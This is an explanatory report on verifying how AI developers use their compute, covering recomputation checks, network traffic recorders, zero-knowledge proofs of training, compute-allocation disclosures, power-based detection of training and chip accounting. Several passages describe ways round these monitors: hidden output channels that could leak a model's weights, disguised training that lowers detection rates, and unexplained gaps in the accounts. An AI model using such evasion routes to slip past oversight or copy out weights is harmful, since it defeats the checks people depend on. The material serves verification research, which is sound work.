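‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½( ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ ) < ε

The double bars mean the distance between two checkpoints, each treated as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The ratio is the gap between the two results divided by how far the model moved during the segment. A verifier can set the tolerance ε by repeating honest segments several times and measuring how much the results vary.

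Any tolerance in a check leaves some room to hide things. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that in a cluster running finished models, each token of output could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information even with the best published checks. At full load, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cheater controls all the output.

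Another approach is for the developer to record whatever affects the rounding, so that the verifier can reproduce it exactly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, lists the details a developer would have to log. When a cluster runs a finished model, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra record can be a single whole number. The draft also describes software that reproduces the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, so the verifier need not own the same chips. The software is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

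The remaining option is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. A system called Verde does this and gets identical results from several kinds of Nvidia GPU. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes its V4 model's computations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

Forced repeatability slows the whole training run, which is the main objection to it. Sampling leaves the verifier little to recompute, but every step has to be repeatable because any step might be checked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% when training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Most of it came from the backward pass of attention, which calculates how to adjust the part of the model that relates words to one another. That operation ran 23% to 82% slower, and the slowdown was greater for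 longer texts.

Making training repeatable may slow larger models more, because developers often split each layer across several chips that must constantly add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the existing repeatable settings for this exchange reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and they propose writing new software to avoid the loss. Even the milder slowdown would add between $1.6 million and $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million run, putting a developer that accepts it alone slightly behind its competitors.

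Even if training were perfectly repeatable, hardware faults would still occur. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would then contain 100 to 1,000 errors. If these were spread over a million pieces of the run, they would spoil 0.01% to 0.1% of the records, which is as many as a careful cheater might falsify.

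A mismatch therefore cannot count as proof of cheating, but if a developer can blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks won't deter cheating. The low-trust draft calls for tests to establish the normal rate of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure that reveals more detail until the cause is clear. Two states could write such a procedure into a treaty. A developer disclosing unilaterally would have to propose one in advance, and the rival could still interpret a mismatch however it liked.

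### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

The developer writes the transcript, which can be internally consistent and still be made up. A verifier would like some evidence that the developer did not write, and the cables of a data centre are a promising source.

The traffic recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues sends the verifier only fingerprints of the data passing through it, while the developer keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick some fingerprints and ask for the matching data. The developer must produce it and show, by recomputation, that the declared work accounts for it. The device also rewrites unused parts of each message and evens out the timing, since either could carry a hidden signal.

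Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They point out that others have already built fast versions of the main components for stock exchanges and military networks.

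The design suits clusters that run finished models better than clusters that train new ones. When people use a model, their questions and its answers continually cross the cluster's boundary, and a verifier can rerun any of these exchanges. During training, almost all the traffic stays among the chips. The low-trust draft offers two workarounds. The verifier could treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit and record only what enters and leaves it, but this would give no direct view of the steps in between. Or it could record the links between the chips, but the traffic there is so heavy that the recorder would probably have to sample it.

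*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines the recorders with a sealed facility that repeats the work. The developer attaches labels to the fingerprints, such as "these are an answer to a request" or "these are a file download", and the facility tests whether the labels are true. The computer that repeats a job never receives the declared answer, so it cannot copy that answer. The developer fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches a fingerprint. If the repeated job gives a different result, that leads to an investigation.

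The facility can also re-examine old records with newer software, so a developer that wanted to disguise a job would have to evade detection by programs that did not exist when it ran the job. The target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The draft includes a request for readers to find mistakes in the design.

Amodo is one of two groups that have moved on to physical equipment. Its pilot attaches network recorders to a rack of Nvidia H200s and checks the recorded work with a method called DiFR. DiFR feeds a finished answer back through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again word by word, and tests whether the declared model would plausibly have produced it. The method tolerates rounding noise and can detect changes such as storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, but it applies to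 the use of a model, not to its training. Amodo is also studying whether engineers can split the light in the fastest data-centre cables without disturbing the traffic, which will largely determine whether recording the links between chips is practical.

Lucid Computing's test site uses racks of H100 servers. The red team there, not Lucid, has technical authority over the test plan. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. Those figures would be more useful to a rival than another design, because nobody has yet shown how these checks perform on a working cluster under attack.

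### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Recomputation requires a place where machines handle the developer's secrets on the verifier's behalf. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that need by letting a developer prove that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer does all the work on its own machines and hands over a short file that anyone can check.

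To build such a proof, the developer first writes the calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers and commits to the values that satisfy them. A model's arithmetic consists mostly of long sums, which a technique called sumcheck can verify efficiently. If the developer claims a total for 2ⁿ terms, the check takes *n* rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that must agree with its previous replies. Each round halves the remaining problem. A false total passes only if a random number is one of the few points where the false formula and the true one agree, which essentially never happens with numbers about 256 bits long.

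The largest model in a published proof of a training step has 13 billion parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a step of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

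This is impressive cryptography, but it is far from proving a whole training run. It covers one step on one example, and most of the model does not change. According to Liao and colleagues, earlier proofs of a complete network's training had reached only tens of millions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network.

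Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured several systems and found more than one reason the proofs are so slow. AI chips are fast because they use short, imprecise numbers, while many proof systems use very long, exact ones. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model. When Xia and colleagues ran the LoRA software, which Wang helped to write, on a model with 13 billion parameters and a longer text, one step took 327 seconds and would not have fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times the resources needed to run it.

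If that ratio held for full training, proving every step of a month-long run would take the same chips more than 80 years. Sampling helps here too. If the run had a million steps, proving a random 300 would take about 30% as much chip time as the run itself, which is still a lot but no longer unreasonable.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how its finished model scored on a test. An auditor decides what kind of test to run, the developer commits to the finished model, and the auditor then chooses the test material. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the operations they measured took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

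This proof shows nothing about how the developer trained the model, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training. It supports the same kind of claim as the attested audits of Schnabl and colleagues, without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. Like the audit prototype, it tests a simplified copy of the model, here with the numbers rounded to integers.

### The case for proving frontier training

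A deeper problem for training is that proofs built on whole numbers verify a whole-number approximation of the calculation, which differs slightly from what the chips computed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the arithmetic the chips actually performed, including rounding. They argue that this is feasible for frontier models in about 36 months (mid-2029) and would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Baker and colleagues had reported an overhead of about 500,000 times.

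Most of the saving comes from not proving most of the run. Before training, the developer commits to its procedure, its dataset and its starting weights:

*h* = H( H(procedure) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) )

A root is a single fingerprint of a large collection that lets the developer later reveal one item and prove that it belongs to the collection. During training, the chips fingerprint six tables of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and a recorder on the network independently fingerprints the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks a step. The developer repeats that step from a saved copy of the model and proves that randomly chosen entries in the tables follow from the committed procedure, data and weights, without showing the auditor the procedure.

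The sampling formula also applies within each table. If a verifier checks 4,605 entries, a change to 1% of the table escapes detection with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, but a change to one entry in a million escapes more than 99% of the time. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on what fraction of the entries a cheater would need to change.

Only one part of the 2% to 10% overhead, the slowdown from forced repeatability, was measured in training, using a small model on eight GPUs. Fingerprinting would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, although the tested version was slower. The auditor's challenges would add further overhead. The paper's figures imply that proving one complete training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. The paper predicts that a mix of challenges, many of them smaller than that, would use a fraction of a percent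 of the training budget.

The design is not yet a working system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter, which nobody has done for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with just one million parameters, and they accept that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

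The plan also starts with the easiest kind of training, the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word. Many leading models are now "mixtures of experts", which choose a few specialised parts for each word while they run, so the developer would have to commit to those choices as well. Reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres would need further extensions. Even if the method works, a developer could therefore prove how it built the base model but have no proof of the later training that gave the model its most worrying skills.

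## What do workload logs reveal about what the computing is for?

A developer could start publishing workload logs fairly soon, whereas cryptographic proofs of frontier training are still years away. It would need records of its jobs and somebody to check them, but no new chips or sealed facility. It already has some of these records, because anyone who runs thousands of chips has to schedule the work on them. Unlike attestation or recomputation, a log can also include the purpose of each job, but readers would have to trust the developer's description.

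In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, proposed turning such logs into a regular report called a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). A company would report how it divides its computing power among uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs something like this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Even a rule about safeguards has this weakness, since a company could switch them off on some of its chips.

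Lifland considers the audit essential and publication merely desirable. But when disclosure is one-sided, a rival has no right to see the auditor's private findings, so it may see only the public report.

### What goes into the log

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out what the log should contain. Every entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The other fields depend on the kind of job:

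| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it used | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, usually a transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An access key | Model, tokens, usually a transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
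| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, usually a transcript | The jobs it monitors |

The transcript is missing where the company has promised not to keep the conversation, as it does for some business customers.

The links matter because AI agents now start many research jobs themselves. A conversation between an engineer and a coding agent uses little computing, but the agent may then launch an experiment that occupies thousands of chips. With the links, an auditor can trace the experiment back to the conversation.

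Dean and Larsen give invented examples of log entries. In one, a user called mchen spends 96,000 GPU-hours running "train.py" on a dataset called "web-mix-v9", which is fairly clearly training a new model. In another, rlopez spends 12,400 GPU-hours running "evals.py" on "rl-envs-v2", a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This could be a safety test or a check on whether the latest training method made the model more capable. An auditor would have to read the code, and perhaps ask rlopez, to find out which it was.

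### Turning jobs into percentages

An hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one, so the company converts everything to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The share of computing that goes to a category is then

share = Σ(*w* × *h*) for the category ÷ Σ(*w* × *h*) for all chips, including idle ones

where *h* is the number of hours and *w* is how many H100s that type of chip counts as.

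The choice of *w* can change the answer. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours serving customers on H100s and 1,000 hours doing research on a newer chip. Research makes up 67% of the total if the newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75% if it counts as three. Both ratios could be right, because a chip might well be twice as fast at one kind of work and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

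The company also has to decide which chips to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that computing belongs to the developer, which may be unable to move it to research. If a developer uses 66 of its 100 units of computing for research, and its cloud partners use another 50 to serve its models, counting the partners' chips lowers the research share from 66% to 44%. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warned that ambiguities like this could open loopholes in laws that depend on computing totals, and proposed principles for accounting standards that would be harder to game.

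Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. "Capabilities" work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. The remaining research is "non-capabilities". Safeguard classifiers, the models that check for misuse, have their own category. So do idle chips, which include spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use.

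In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show two invented disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has moved computing away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
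| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including the customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% of computing to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

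### The public report and the audit

The company might publish a report every two weeks with the shares, the method, the chip ratios, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

The sampling formula for recomputation also applies here. If a tenth of the computing in that category went to capabilities research, 30 independent draws would include at least one capabilities project about 96% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise it from a short description.

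According to Lifland, the auditor must establish that the visible computing was used as the company claims and that the company has no hidden computing, which no log can show by itself.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a company that had agreed to slow down would be under much more pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is a forecast for a proposed audit and depends on those measures working. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

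How much an error of 6% matters depends on what a rival fears. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, then a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%. That is still far below 66%, so a rival could be confident that the company had slowed down. But in a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. At full theoretical speed, they could perform the 10²⁶ operations needed for the large training run in the earlier examples in about 19 days, so the same report would do little to reassure a rival that fears one secret model.

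Dean and Larsen propose to discourage lying by having companies publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a Californian law, and move later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to prompt a lot of checking inside companies, because a chief executive who might be liable for a false figure has a good reason to check it. The penalties wouldn't stop executives who are prepared to lie, or employees who put false entries in the log without the executives' knowledge.

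### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published the first real figures of this kind on 17 September 2026, two months before the proposal, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown days earlier. One of the three measurements was the allocation of computing, which Anthropic called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

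Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and research led by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). These are shares of research computing, not of all of Anthropic's computing.

The invented full-speed company in the VCAD proposal has nearly the same ratio, with 4 of its 68 percentage points of research going to non-capabilities work. But the categories may not match, because Dean and Larsen count research that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, and a company might reasonably call some of it safety work.

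Financial reports allow a rough conversion to a share of all computing. Epoch AI, working from press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them, so research took about 60% of the total. If that split still held in July 2026, safety research used a little under 4% of Anthropic's computing. Estimates like this also give a rival a crude, independent check on the developer's log. A company that reported using 20% of its computing for research while its accounts implied 60% would need to explain the difference.

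Anthropic made the estimates itself, but said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures in future. One of these organisations, METR, has since reviewed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

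In the same September post, Anthropic also estimates that its AI model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. This is a share of tasks, not of computing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Using Claude is a sensible way to process so many tasks, but a suspicious rival would not accept grades from the developer's own model.

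IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less computing than frontier training, so its share of computing doesn't directly measure the effort that goes into it. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses almost no computing. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a company neglects safety, and a company could raise its share by running wasteful safety experiments.

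A single week is also a short period. It might fall just before a large training run or in the middle of one, and a developer that picks the week after the fact can pick a flattering one. A fixed timetable, like the two-week cycle Dean and Larsen suggest, would remove that choice.

Isolated percentages are even harder to interpret. Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing behind the model use it covered. That is a substantial increase, but a rival can't tell how large the programme was without knowing how much use it covered. In a full disclosure, the categories add up to 100%, so a company can't increase one category's share without reducing another's.

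### Telling training from serving

A verifier can check one part of the log against the physical behaviour of the chips. Chips training a model work in step because they have to keep combining their results, while chips serving customers can handle each batch of data separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several signs of this difference. It cites the training of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, during which power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts when the chips changed activity together.

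Researchers published at least four tests of this idea in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from sensors built into nine types of GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp instead put a probe around a GPU's power supply, because an operator can fake the built-in readings. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other programs, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data.

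Both of those methods learn from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the work that the operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. This requires no guesses about how an operator might disguise its training. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200 at Amodo, running a small model with 168 million parameters. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the simulated power consumption of a whole data centre.

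| Study | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | 98.2% accuracy | Detection fell to 43% for one disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% for one disguise, and at least 98% with a second test |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9%, for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a full day, for the strongest disguise |

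Hiding training can also require more computing. In small-scale experiments, the one disguise that evaded the method of Kimpson and colleagues increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

False alarms become a problem at the scale of a real cluster. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive readings look suspicious. On one GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. A verifier would have to combine readings from many chips or investigate only a sample of the alarms.

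The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the verifier forgets to record some innocent work, constant false alarms reveal the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem. A developer that invites an auditor to make the recordings would therefore have to let the auditor control the recording conditions.

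### From activity to purpose

Even a perfect detector of training would not sort computing into the categories used in a disclosure, because capabilities research and safety research both involve training models and running them. In reinforcement learning, for instance, much of the time is spent running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which is the same activity as running it to answer customers.

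| Job | Main activity | Category in the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | Training | Capabilities research |
| Training a model purely to study how it deceives | Training | Non-capabilities research |
| Producing attempts for reinforcement learning | Running a model | Capabilities research |
| Helping a software company fix its code | Running a model | Serving customers |
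| Helping an intelligence agency find flaws in foreign software | Running a model | Serving customers |

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between hostile states, questions the usefulness of totals for this reason. It argues that the split between training and running models reveals little about whether a state is following more specific rules, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual jobs. It also concedes that a job's purpose may be hard to define with software.

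Human reviewers face a similar difficulty telling safety research from capabilities research. A team that develops a way to spot errors in a model's reasoning could use it to catch a model that is misleading people, or to make the model more capable by rewarding it for avoiding errors. The code and data for the original experiment would be the same in either case, and the team might not choose between the two uses until months after the log entry.

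Dean and Larsen accept that they have no precise definition of capabilities computing. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from computing it labels non-capabilities. Classifying mixed research as capabilities helps, because a project with some safety benefit still falls under the limit.

This is a reasonable answer for a limit on the pace of research, which can work despite small mistakes. But it leaves reviewers to predict which projects will produce large gains, and researchers are often surprised by their own results. Dean and Larsen rank misclassification among the problems that worry them most. Staff under pressure to reach a target may gradually label more of their work as safety research without anyone intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company is not doing this, so that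 a false statement would at least be on record.

They offer no comparable answer for military use, because they designed VCAD to show how fast a company is developing AI, not whom it serves. The log would record the intelligence agency's access key, the model and the number of tokens. If the agency's contract forbids keeping conversations, there would be no transcript. Even a transcript might not show whether the agency meant to defend software or attack it. The public report would combine the agency's use with everyone else's.

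A rival company and a rival state could therefore react quite differently to the same disclosure. When the share of computing used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, the company sees a competitor that has slowed its research, while the state sees more than twice as much capacity for running finished models and can't tell from the report how much of it the armed forces use.

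## Can a developer show that it has no other training run?

A developer's claim that it trained nothing else covers every chip it could have used, including chips nobody else knows about. Baker and colleagues divide verifying this into three parts: checking the declared work, accounting for everything the chips in known data centres did, and ruling out hidden data centres or chips scattered across many small sites.

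Baker and colleagues consider a scheme roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater needs only one opening and would pick the part with the weakest checks. Even excellent evidence about declared work adds little if nobody has looked for hidden chips.

A developer can hire an auditor to check its declared work without involving the rival. It can also provide fairly strong evidence about its known data centres, because it controls the machines and can let the auditor install meters. But it can't rule out hidden capacity on its own, because that evidence has to come from organisations it doesn't control, such as chip makers, cloud companies and foreign intelligence services.

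Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole task. Three use security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could start soonest, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. The six layers are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and it may miss anything smaller.

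### Adding up the work

The method for known data centres is compute accounting, which means adding up all the declared work and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how special hardware could automate it. In their design, flexHEG for short, a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can see everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. If anyone tries to open the case, it erases the keys that sign its records. The accounting would work like this:

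1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its AI chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the result.
2. When another chip uses that result, its own processor adds the new operations and passes the receipt on. It also tracks where the earlier operations came from, so that nobody counts them twice.
3. At the end of a training run, the receipts lead back to the random numbers the model started from and give the total computing behind it.
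4. The developer adds up the receipts for all its jobs, along with records of idle time, and compares the sum with the capacity of its data centres.

If the jobs on the receipts add up to the chips' full capacity and none contributed to a run above some limit, those chips had no time for such a run. The processors can combine the receipts and release only that conclusion, so the rival doesn't see the individual jobs.

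The same hardware could let a developer make promises about the future. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner sets a rule for its own chips, such as a maximum size for training runs, and cannot remove it for a fixed period. Others could verify that the rule was in force. This would suit a developer acting alone, although it involves restraint as well as disclosure.

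Nobody sells flexHEG chips yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and sealed processors for checks between states. Voluntary disclosure doesn't fit either case neatly, because the developer is cooperating but the rival can't be sure of that.

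Counting operations also has limits that better hardware won't remove. The receipts cover work done on enrolled chips, but a model can benefit from work done elsewhere, such as when another model wrote its training data. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem but think it is probably solvable. A system can also consist of several separately trained models, each below the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable, and suggest looking for large numbers of similar runs to detect it.

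### Accounting without special chips

Until such hardware exists, an auditor would have to infer the chips' work from outside. Electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active, but not how many operations they performed. According to Baker and colleagues, chips achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the software. This fraction is called utilisation. One of their methods estimates how much chip time the declared work explains:

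explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The auditor's estimate of how many chip-hours a job used depends heavily on the utilisation it assumes. Suppose a developer's chips run at 50%. If the auditor assumes 40%, a job that used 80 chip-hours appears to have used 100, which leaves 20 for secret work. If the auditor cautiously assumes 60%, a job that used 100 chip-hours appears to have used only 83, and an honest developer appears to be hiding 17.

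Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, though a rival company is unlikely to offer such engineering advice. Another of their methods checks whether the chips' physical behaviour fits the declared jobs. The current sensor that Kimpson tested might help here, since an auditor could worry less about unexplained hours if the sensor clearly showed that the chips were not training.

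Even a very good audit would leave some error. Throughput during Meta's Llama 3 training run, for example, varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

### How large a run fits in the gap

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips of the H100 class, and an audit explains all but 6% of their time over 90 days. (Dean and Larsen hope to reach a similar error with their strengthened audit.) *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula for the amount of computing:

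operations = theoretical speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and 6% of the fleet is 6,000 chips:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 6,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵

The unexplained time is enough to train a model well above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The total is the same whether 6,000 chips are unexplained for the whole period or the entire fleet is unexplained for about five days.

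The maximum size of a hidden run grows in proportion to both the gap and the size of the fleet. A 3% gap would allow a run of about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. With a million chips, a 6% gap would allow 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

How small the gap needs to be depends on what size of run the rival fears. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the limits in several proposed agreements, which differ by a factor of 1,000 for training alone. This table shows how many H100s could reach each threshold in 90 days, and the gap in the accounts that would hide them:

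| Threshold, in operations | H100s needed | Gap in a fleet of 100,000 | Gap in a fleet of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (MIRI's proposed limit for further training of an existing model) | 32 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's proposed limit for training) | 320 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 3,200 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ (two other proposed treaties) | 320,000 | More than the whole fleet | 32% |

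For a fixed threshold, an audit of a fleet ten times as large has to be ten times as precise. A developer with a million chips would have to account for 99.7% of the chips' time to rule out another training run at the EU threshold. The normal daily variation that Meta saw is several times larger than the remaining 0.3%.

There is a reasonable case for a threshold that rises with the frontier. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that whoever has the most computing power will still have the most capable models, and can use them to defend against weaker ones. On this view, a secret run using 6% of a developer's chips matters less than one using most of them, however large the fleet becomes. This is more reassuring to a rival that fears losing a race than to one that fears a particular weapon, because the computing power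 needed to build that weapon doesn't rise with the size of the developer's fleet, and better algorithms may reduce it.

### Chips that were never enrolled

Suppose that the developer in the example has another 10,000 chips, beyond the 100,000 it declared, in a building it has not mentioned. It enrols the declared chips in a perfect accounting system and explains 100% of their time. The receipts it gives the rival are genuine, and identical to those an honest developer with no second building would give.

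Better cryptography can't solve this problem, because the chips in the second building signed nothing. Comparing the receipts with total capacity doesn't help either, because the capacity figure comes from the developer's own list of chips. The rival needs a chip count from a source other than the developer.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by a register of chips and random inspections. They expect good coverage because fairly few multinational companies own most of the relevant chips. But they accept that it would be very hard to prove conclusively that a government has no secret data centre, since the government could press companies to falsify their records.

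*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers can increasingly split one training run across many small data centres, so there may be no large one to find.

A company could start this process itself by asking a financial auditor to compare its chip purchases and rental bills with its list of enrolled chips. This would make a large omission risky, but a small one could be hard to spot. For example, 3,200 H100s at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use, would cost about $96 million, or around 1.4% of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in 2025.

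Rented chips require a separate check because a cloud company can confirm how much computing it sold to a developer, but doesn't know what the developer rented elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information, and that they report each customer's use to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. Neither measure would cover a government's own machines if it let the developer use them.

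### Sales and location records

Anyone can already make a rough count of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have identifiable owners too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, a million H100s could perform about 300 runs at the EU threshold every 90 days. The unaccounted-for chips presumably have many different owners, but a public count is still far from being able to rule out a cluster of 3,200 among them.

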